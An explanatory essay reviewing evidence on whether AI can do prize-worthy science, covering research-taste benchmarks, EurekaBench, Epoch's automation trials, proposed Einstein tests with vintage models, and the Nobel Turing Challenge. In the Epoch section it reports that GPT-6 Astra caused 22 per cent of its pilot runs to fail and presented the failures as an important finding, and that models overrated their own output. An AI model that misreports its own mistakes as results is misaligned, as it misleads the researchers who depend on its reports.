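Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker attempt's final score. They count the full 40 hours for the weaker attempt, and only the hours needed to reach that score for the stronger one. If the AI matches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its efficiency is 40/20, or 2. If the expert matches the AI's final score after 10 hours, the AI's efficiency is 10/40, or 0.25. They take a geometric mean across attempts and tasks, so that a 4 and a 1 average to 2. They measure the newest models indirectly, by comparing them with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and converting the result into human units.

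Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but its final results were only 1.14 times as good. Both can be true because progress on such tasks usually slows down, so an attempt that gets ahead early may not end up far ahead.

The human participants were 24 people with research experience related to their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, whereas Opus 5.5's figure is an average of up to six attempts per task. This favours the humans, and so does their larger budget. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. But the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, as many of them presumably would at work.

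The models were still worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest humans first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions against the existing literature for original ideas. It found no submission with a genuinely new component. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, 72 per cent combined published methods and 8 per cent modified one. The tasks may not need invention. If so, TasteVal measures skill at good, ordinary research and might not capture a laureate's advantage.

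### Discovering invented laws

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) avoided contamination by testing an AI system on invented science. Rowstron and Chadha, of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, built five simulated worlds. The worlds were based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, and each had about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. The AI system, called Albert, had up to 24 hours and three to six fictitious instruments to find each world's rules.

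Albert divides the work among several roles, all played by the same model:

1. An explorer takes some first measurements.
2. A theorist proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
3. A director picks the hypothesis most worth testing, or decides that the theory is complete.
4. A technician runs the experiment without changing the plan.
5. A chronicler summarises old records when they become too long.

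Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the director submits a theory. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and four of the five in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found all five causal rules but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, where every model missed some of the same rules. GPT-5.5's total was therefore at most about 18 out of 25.

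The scoring was lenient in two ways. Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three attempts in each world. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a world on each attempt will solve it at least once in three attempts about 70 per cent of the time. They also didn't deduct points for false laws, so an answer with three real laws and two false ones scored the same as an answer with only the three real ones.

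The result is decent evidence against the view that language models can only restate laws they have read. But it doesn't show how AI compares with scientists, because Rowstron and Chadha report no human attempts. A good physicist given a day in the physics world might find all five rules or only two.

### From an observation to an explanation

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to natural science as researchers practise it. It contains 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, chosen with specialists in six fields. An AI agent receives a puzzling observation and a way to run experiments, usually a simulator. It then has four hours to explain what causes the observation.

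One problem concerns ARC, a design for a tokamak, which is a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor that holds hot gas (plasma) in a magnetic field. It goes like this:

1. *Observation.* Physicists have several models of how turbulence carries heat and particles through the plasma. Two of them agree on how well the reactor holds its energy but disagree by a factor of two on how much fusion power it produces.
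2. *Experiments.* The agent changes the conditions in a simulator and records what happens. GPT-6 Astra made small changes to the temperature and density at three distances from the centre, across five models of turbulence, in 190 runs.
3. *Mechanism.* The agent submits a written explanation, a program that makes predictions from it, and a laboratory log. The physicists' explanation is that the models put the heat and particles in different places. Fusion power rises roughly with the square of the pressure, so the distribution matters as well as the total. Two equal regions with pressures of 1 and 1 produce 1² + 1² = 2 units of power, but regions with pressures of 1.5 and 0.5 produce 2.5.
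4. *Insight.* A good explanation should also help with new questions, such as what turbulence would do to fusion power in a larger reactor or a stronger magnetic field.

Each submission gets three scores. *Constraint tests* check that the mechanism doesn't contradict basic assumptions of the field. *Predictive accuracy* measures how well the program predicts data the agent hasn't seen. *Scientific insight* is the share of a list of yes-or-no questions, 306 across all the problems, for which a judge can derive the answer from the mechanism. Two AI models act as judges of the constraints and insights, and they may run further experiments to check. If a mechanism passes every constraint test, its combined score is

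(*prediction points* + *insight points*) / (*prediction criteria* + *insight questions*)

If it fails even one, its combined score is zero.

| | Combined score | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insight | Problems with a failed constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
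| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

Geng and colleagues found that the two best agents scored just below human scientists on predictive accuracy, close enough to call a tie, although they write in their abstract that agents surpass humans on this measure. The humans scored far higher on insight. Accuracy and insight are only loosely connected. When two agents worked on the same problem, the one with the more accurate predictions had the lower insight score about 40 per cent of the time.

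The human scores come from the progress scientists have already made on each problem, mostly in published papers, rather than from four-hour sessions with the simulator. Research of this kind usually takes months or longer, so the comparison gives the humans far more time. It also favors the humans because Geng and colleagues based some of the insight questions on what those scientists had found. An agent would get no credit for an equally interesting discovery that the questions didn't cover.

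The AI judges may have scored the agents too generously. When Geng and colleagues counted only insights that an agent had both stated and tested itself, Fable 5.1's score dropped from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent. The fusion specialist who reviewed the tokamak submissions liked Fable 5.1's best but thought it was closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. Fable 5.1 suspected that a simulator setting caused one effect but didn't change the setting to check. Lack of time is also a weak excuse for failing to meet a constraint.

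### A research organisation's own work

Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, has tested AI on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing charts. It grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent in the first round. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the tested models' output length that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

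*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to tell which findings mattered most. They also rated their own output above better work by humans.

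The lack of passes is less striking than it sounds. Before publishing the first round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready. The standard is also one small organisation's judgement of its own work, and some of it concerns house style. Still, Astra's pilot experiment would be a bad mistake in any laboratory.

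### Why the results disagree

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra took both tests that have human scores. On TasteVal, their estimated efficiency was 1.72 and 1.60 times the experts', though with wide margins of error. On EurekaBench, their combined scores were less than half the humans'. Since the same models took both tests, the difference must come from the tests.

The most obvious difference between TasteVal and EurekaBench is the field, but familiarity with the field doesn't seem to be enough for agents to do well. TasteVal covers AI research, which the models' developers know well and have good reason to train them for. Three of EurekaBench's problems are in computer science, including two about how language models behave, and the agents did relatively badly on those as well, though three problems are too few to be sure.

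Feedback probably matters more. On TasteVal, a researcher learns the score of each submission within minutes and can keep whatever raises it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen too. But Geng and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance. Insight then added 15.8 percentage points more to its combined score on the tokamak problem, and 32.5 points more on a problem about a worm's nervous system. Fable 5.1 could evidently find many insights that it hadn't looked for without the questions.

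The tests also reward different things. TasteVal gives full credit for a solution that works, even if nobody understands why, while EurekaBench gives most of its insight credit for understanding. TasteVal's rule suits engineering and some chemistry, where a better catalyst is valuable whether or not anyone can explain it. Nobel committees have rewarded both kinds of work, so either rule is acceptable for comparing AI with laureates.

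### Can anyone measure problem choice?

All of these tests leave out most of how researchers choose problems. Si and colleagues set the topics, and Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems as part of research taste but say they don't measure it.

Jaffe and Sherburn describe three kinds of test that other researchers have tried. These ask a model to rank finished papers, match its ideas to papers that later became influential, or check whether it prefers the same proposals as experts. Each has a serious weakness. A model may have memorised which papers succeeded. Matching ideas to influential papers rewards a model for proposing what the rest of the field went on to do, so it would penalise a good problem that everyone else missed. The execution study by Si and colleagues suggests that experts' preferences are a poor guide to what will work.

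A direct way to compare how well AI and experts choose problems is to let each side choose, have equally skilled people work on the problems, and compare the results. The 2025 study did this for ideas within fixed topics, through random assignment. But the best problems to choose often have a low chance of success, so a small test can be misleading. Suppose Carol picks problems with a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 1 unit, and Dan picks problems with a 5 per cent chance of a result worth 100. Dan's choices are worth 5 units each on average and Carol's only 0.9. But if each chooses ten problems, Dan has about a 60 per cent chance of getting no results, and Carol will then look like the better judge. With 50 problems each, that chance falls to about 8 per cent, but at 100 hours per problem, the test would take 10,000 hours of skilled work.

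So problem choice is measurable in principle, but only with a large and expensive test, and nobody seems to have run one.

### How good were the human experts?

There also seems to be no published test of open-ended research in which a laureate competed against an AI. Existing tests compared AI with language specialists, AI researchers, researchers who wrote recent papers, and the staff standard at Epoch AI.

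TasteVal's figure, the only one that puts an AI clearly ahead, compares the AI with the best of about three expert attempts at each task. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above a typical attempt. That is a respectable standard, but some of that margin is luck, and a laureate working in their own specialty might well do much better. An AI that beats these experts could therefore match a typical laureate at choosing experiments or still be some way behind.

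## Could an AI make a past breakthrough from what was known at the time?

Nobody has yet funded a contest in which laureates and AI systems choose their own problems. A cheaper test is whether an AI can make a great past discovery again using only the knowledge of the time. Later experience has already confirmed that these discoveries were correct and important, so an AI that made one would show something much closer to a laureate's ability than an exam score does.

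Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 chemistry prize, proposed such a test in February 2026. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

People now call this the Einstein test, which has more than one version. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives a cutoff of 1901 and a different target, Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect and the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid.

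The choice of cutoff matters a great deal. Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907, when he realized that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. By the middle of 1911 he had published two papers that used it, and the second predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. A model trained on everything published through 1911 could therefore get the idea from Einstein's papers, though it would still have to work out the difficult mathematics that took him years.

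### A protocol for the test

Five researchers published a more detailed plan for an Einstein test in May 2026. It works like this:

1. The developers submit the AI's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough without telling the developers. It assembles a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough and removes all later knowledge. The AI can train on this dataset and consult it during the test, and the testers check that it has no other source of knowledge.
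3. The testers tell the AI which unsolved problem to work on, without pointing to the clues that later turned out to matter.
4. A team of experts acts as the AI's research assistant. If the AI asks for the result of an experiment that scientists of the time had done or could have done, the team supplies the data. If the experiment wasn't feasible then, the AI can design another, which the team has to carry out.
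5. The attempt ends when the AI solves the problem, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The hidden choice in step 2 stops developers from preparing a model for a particular discovery. It also makes the test expensive, because each new target has its own cutoff and needs a new model trained from scratch. The plan leaves the time limits and number of breakthroughs for experts to decide later, and nobody seems to have carried it out.

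Step 3 is hard to keep neutral. For special relativity, the five researchers suggest asking the AI to explain the behaviour of light or the slowing of moving clocks, known as time dilation. But nobody had measured time dilation by 1905. It is a consequence of the theory, so a prompt that mentions it gives away much of the answer.

Step 4 could give the AI more help than Einstein had. An AI working on gravity might ask how far the Sun bends starlight. Astronomers first tried to measure this in 1912 and could have succeeded in better weather, so the team would arguably have to supply the answer. Einstein finished his theory without that measurement, which nobody made until 1919.

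Einstein would have failed at step 5. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published the wrong equations for gravity in 1913. They had considered nearly the right ones but rejected them because they mistakenly thought these equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein believed only details remained. Under the protocol, his attempt would have ended there, two years before he found the correct equations.

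### Models that have read only old text

The easiest approach, telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911, doesn't reliably work. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), later knowledge still affects the model's answers, especially when it is only indirectly connected to the question. The alternative is a vintage model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date.

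Michael Hla made the most direct attempt at the Einstein test with GPT-1900, a vintage model he described in the blog post *Machina Mirabilis*. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that it has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Hla then gave the model observations from landmark experiments that the physics of 1900 couldn't explain, and asked it to explain them.

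Some answers came close to Einstein's ideas of 1905 and 1907. In one, the model wrote that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, and in another it suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. Hla thought the model was too small to do any meaningful reasoning but saw glimpses of intuition in it.

Even the glimpses are weak evidence. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length, so part of the first answer could have come from the model's training text. Einstein also specified how much energy each portion of light carries, which led to a prediction that experimenters could check. Hla also knew the right answers, and someone who reads many vague answers with relativity in mind will probably find a few that resemble it.

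In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They want to learn how well such models can anticipate later events and inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. They also quote Hassabis's question about general relativity, but talkie can't be used to answer it because the theory was published 15 years before the model's training text ends.

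Talkie's most informative result so far is in programming. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write others. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, the models did far worse than similar models trained on the web. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by shifting its letters and produced the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, which is impressive for a model that has never read about a digital computer, but it is far easier than discovering general relativity.

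Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic.

### How later knowledge leaks in

Talkie has given some facts from after its cutoff date. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws, though it got some details wrong, such as the year of his first farm act.

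If a vintage model produced a slightly garbled version of relativity, it would be hard to tell whether the model had worked it out or had picked it up from a later book mistakenly included in its training data.

Later knowledge can get into the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that modern AI-based software for turning scanned pages into text can also insert present-day facts into historical documents. Talkie's developers used conventional software instead, but it makes many errors, which they suspect is one reason for talkie's poor scores.

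One rough check is to compare how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. The usual measure is bits per byte, and a lower number means better predictions. *A Language Model from 1913*, which introduces a vintage model called TypewriterLM, reports these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
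| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 (a modern model) | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

All four models are much worse at predicting text from after their cutoff, so the vintage models probably weren't trained on much later text. But a few leaked pages about relativity could invalidate an Einstein test while hardly changing a model's average accuracy over all text.

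### Discoveries in disguise

Another way to separate reasoning from memory is to disguise a past discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small study of this kind with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The model received two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterprets the existing theory, ideally by making the same predictions with fewer assumptions. Special relativity, for example, matches the predictions of Hendrik Lorentz's earlier theory but does not need an ether, the invisible medium once thought to carry light.

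The model received each case in three forms. The first used the real names, the second replaced every name with a meaningless label, and the third also left out the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Case | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Special relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
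| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relativity survived the disguise because its formula contains the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. Without relativity, the model's score on the disguised cases falls to 35 per cent. (The loser in the quasicrystal case was Linus Pauling, who insisted that the crystals were ordinary ones grown together.)

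*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that on these cases the model behaves as if it were recalling and not judging. That fits the historical cases. But if the constructed cases are invented, the model can't have remembered them, and its score on them still dropped from 83 to 25 per cent when the names were removed. Another explanation is that removing the names also removed meaning. A physicist would also struggle with a theory in which "mass" and "light" were replaced by arbitrary labels. The study has only five cases, each repeated 12 times, and no human scores. It is a useful warning that success on a famous discovery may be memory, but it provides little evidence about larger models.

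### Predicting planets without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided historical text altogether. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Later that century Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

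*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The team, which included the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, wanted to know whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. The experiment had three stages:

1. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.
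2. They then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. If the model had already learned something equivalent to Newton's law, this should have been easy.
3. They searched for the formula that best matched the forces it reported.

The reported forces were poor, and the formulas made no physical sense. Each of the five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. For one sample, the best match was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. A simpler program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the data were good enough to find it.

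Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It never learned this well, and without a good measure of distance it had little hope of finding a law that depends on distance.

Fixing the coordinates wasn't enough. The improved model looked back over 100 past positions and fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler had done. Liu and colleagues got something like Newton's law only when they limited the model to the two latest positions. The reason is that, over a short time step,

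*next position* ≈ 2 × *current position* − *previous position* + *acceleration* × (*time step*)²

When the model has only two positions to work from, it needs the acceleration, which gravity determines. With this limit, the correct force appeared almost perfectly in the model's internal activity. The version that fitted ellipses still made better predictions, so training purely for prediction would favour Kepler's approach over Newton's.

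The reply shows that this type of model can represent Newton's law, but not that it can discover the law unaided. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. The model never produced an equation, and they had to know about force to look for it inside the model. Both experiments used small models that were not trained on text, so the results are better evidence about what accurate prediction proves than about what a large language model could do.

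### Can a language model invent a new premise?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that today's language models would fail the Einstein test however much computing power they had. His argument relies on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what follows from given premises, induction is finding a general rule in many examples, and abduction is proposing a new premise that would explain something puzzling.

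Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity because the data gave no reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan. A program that looked for the best fit to the data would have found almost nothing to improve.

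Deduction couldn't have produced Einstein's breakthrough either, because it can't supply its own premises. Zahavy thinks Einstein got his key premise by imagining what it feels like to fall, or to stand in a lift that accelerates through empty space. Language models have no such bodily experience, so he calls them "structurally incapable" of this step. He suggests connecting AI to simulated worlds where it can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable.

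Zahavy concedes that, given the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915, a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity and might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. A model taking Hassabis's version of the test would have the most important of those assumptions, because Einstein published it before 1911. It could therefore pass without the ability that Zahavy says it lacks.

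Several replies deny that inventing a premise takes a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, use the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts:

*E* = *hν*

Here *ν* is the frequency of the light and *h* is a constant. Planck used no thought experiment about bodily sensation. In their telling, he was reacting to the absurd prediction that a hot object should give off infinite energy. Historians mostly say instead that he first found a formula that fitted new measurements, then looked for assumptions that would produce it. That version is more encouraging for AI, because a program can also fit formulas and search for assumptions.

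Balani and Panda still don't think language models can make such a breakthrough. They argue that a model uses as much energy on a wrong answer as on a right one, so nothing forces it to abandon a failing rule. This argument seems weak because developers can penalize errors in software, for instance by having an agent keep working until its predictions match the data, and nobody has shown that Planck's brain used more energy because classical physics was wrong.

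Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, makes the narrower point that some new premises come from recognising that two separately developed structures are the same thing, which requires good notation but not a body. Balani and Panda suggest that Einstein's premise may be one of these, since it treats the two kinds of mass as the same quantity. They also describe a reply by a writer called Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a mostly deductive route. But Feynman started from quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1915, so his route wouldn't help a model with a 1911 cutoff.

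An AI could also have noticed a contradiction between special relativity, which implies that no influence can travel faster than light, and Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such conflicts in the literature, and doubts only that it could choose the right premise to resolve them. But a system that proposes many premises and derives the consequences of each doesn't need to choose correctly the first time. The AI system Albert worked roughly this way when it found laws of invented worlds that no text had described, though it could run as many experiments as time allowed.

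"Structurally incapable" is therefore too strong. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems have since helped produce a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory, although it could easily be wrong. But it still seems plausible that current models are much better at deriving consequences than at finding new premises.

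### Too small, or the wrong kind of system?

The failures of vintage models so far do little to settle this argument, because the models are weak. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. A modern model as small as GPT-1900 would be unlikely to derive general relativity from first principles either, even though its training data would have described the theory many times.

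The shortage of old text makes this hard to fix. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Talkie was trained on exactly 20 per parameter, and GPT-1900 on fewer than 7. Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens in total, nearly 60 times as many as talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, though a 1911 cutoff would leave less. Their collection is also almost entirely in English, while Einstein, Planck and Lorentz published much of their important work in German.

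Developers improve modern models by training them on problems with checkable answers as well as on text. A computer can generate endless algebra and geometry problems that contain no information about the twentieth century, but nobody seems to have trained a vintage model this way on a large scale. Modern models could also write practice material, but it might include knowledge that the cutoff is supposed to exclude.

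Researchers could learn more by testing models on a range of easier discoveries than on a single enormous one. If larger vintage models rediscovered more of the modest advances made in the decade after their training data ends, the likely obstacle would be model size. If they got steadily better at calculation but never proposed a correct new premise, Zahavy's view would look much stronger. The programming results improve slowly with size, but they test adaptation more than invention.

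### What the test would measure

Even with a perfect vintage model, the method would have problems. The person writing the prompt knows what the breakthrough was. Physicists in 1905 faced hundreds of unexplained results, most of which led nowhere. Someone who selects three of them and asks the model for a new theory that explains them has already done much of Einstein's work. One remedy would be to have people who don't know the target write the prompts, but it would be hard to find physicists who don't know about relativity.

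The test also includes only ideas that succeeded. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained a drift in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. An AI that always attributed such anomalies to a flaw in Newton's theory of gravity would be right about Mercury but wrong about Uranus.

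Suppose that 2 out of 100 anomalies need a new theory, and that an AI proposes one for 80 per cent of those and for 30 per cent of the rest. It will propose about 31 new theories, of which fewer than 2 are needed. An Einstein test that used only the 2 anomalies needing a new theory would measure only the 80 per cent rate. A better test would also include anomalies that turned out not to need one, and count the false alarms.

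General relativity is a far higher standard than a typical Nobel Prize. By the end of 1914, 18 people had won the physics prize, including Lorentz, Marie Curie and J. J. Thomson. Sixteen of them were still alive in 1911 and had access to the same knowledge as Einstein, but none of them found the theory. Einstein's own prize citation singles out the photoelectric effect and doesn't mention relativity. An AI that passed a clean version of the test would have done something that almost no laureate could do, so failing it wouldn't show that an AI was less able than most of them.

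Discoveries that several people made independently would be a fairer standard, since they didn't depend on one exceptional mind. Recent discoveries would be better still, because a full-sized modern model could attempt them. In 2025, for example, Google's AI co-scientist proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and it matched a London team's unpublished result. Hindsight was still a problem, because the London scientists had written the question and the AI could read an earlier paper of theirs that contained an important clue.

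## Has AI produced work of prize-winning quality?

New discoveries are better evidence of an AI's scientific ability than rediscoveries, because the answer to an unsolved problem can't have been leaked to it. In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who heads Sony AI, challenged researchers to build an AI that could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The project, called the Nobel Turing Challenge, has a target date of 2050.

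Descriptions of the challenge differ in how much human help they allow. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, a 2020 article, describes Kitano's idea as an AI that coordinates people and computers and might share a prize with them. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* quotes a stricter rule, that the AI must do the research "fully or highly autonomously". *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests a "Nobel-Turing Test" for AI that invents new scientific frameworks. That seems too strict, since Penzias and Wilson won a Nobel Prize for a discovery they made by tracking down noise in an antenna.

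The most detailed criteria come from Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who helps to organise the challenge. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, doesn't require an actual medal, which only living people and organisations can receive. He expects a qualifying system to do seven things:

1. Make a discovery that is new and important.
2. Contribute the decisive idea, not retrieve it from somewhere.
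3. Work at a high level of autonomy, with records to prove it.
4. Provide compelling evidence, from experiment or formal proof.
5. Survive independent replication or checking.
6. Communicate the result faithfully, including its limitations.
7. Succeed on more than one problem.

He grades autonomy separately, from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | All the science |
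| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Several linked tasks, perhaps including hypotheses | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments on a fixed question | Set the question and the permitted actions |
| 4 | Runs a research programme in a broad area | Set goals, resources and limits |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery itself |

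A system can reach a high level without producing good science. Adam, a robot that King's team built in the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the hypotheses based on the results. That is roughly level 3, but Adam's findings would not win a Nobel Prize.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is almost the opposite of Adam. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In *Nobel laureates in Dubai* (Kumar, 2026), Ardem Patapoutian, who shared the 2021 medicine prize, recalled that graduate students used to spend five or six years working out one structure. AlphaFold predicts one in minutes, and its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures.

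David Baker received half of the 2024 chemistry prize for designing new proteins by computer, and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold. Heiner Linke, who chairs the chemistry committee, explained the choice at a meeting of laureates in Lindau in the summer of 2026. *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026) reports that he gave three reasons: the team had published AlphaFold so that others could reproduce it, they had trained it on a public, carefully curated collection of structures, and scientists could verify its predictions.

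AlphaFold does well on evidence, independent checking and importance, but it fails on autonomy, where it reaches level 1 at most. People chose a problem that biologists had worked on for decades, designed the program, selected the training data and decided what to do with the predictions. They also supplied the decisive idea, which was how to build such a predictor. Ernst Ruska won half of the 1986 physics prize for the electron microscope on much the same basis, with the credit going to the inventor rather than the instrument.

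Jumper disputes the view that AlphaFold can only repeat what it has seen. In tests, it predicted shapes that biologists had labelled as novel about as accurately as familiar ones. That is a fair point about novelty, but each new prediction is a small finding about one protein, and 200 million of them are not equivalent to a discovery that changes a field.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has the strongest candidates. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some trivial cases, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that many people considered the conjecture the most important unsolved problem in mathematics.

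For anyone who isn't a number theorist, it is easier to see what the hypothesis implies about counting primes. A standard formula, li(*x*), estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. If π(*x*) is the true number, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every *x* above 2,657,

|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln(*x*) / 8π

(The π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159.) There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis allows an error of up to 550. Computers had confirmed the pattern for very large numbers, but nobody could prove that it always holds.

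On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which concerns primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

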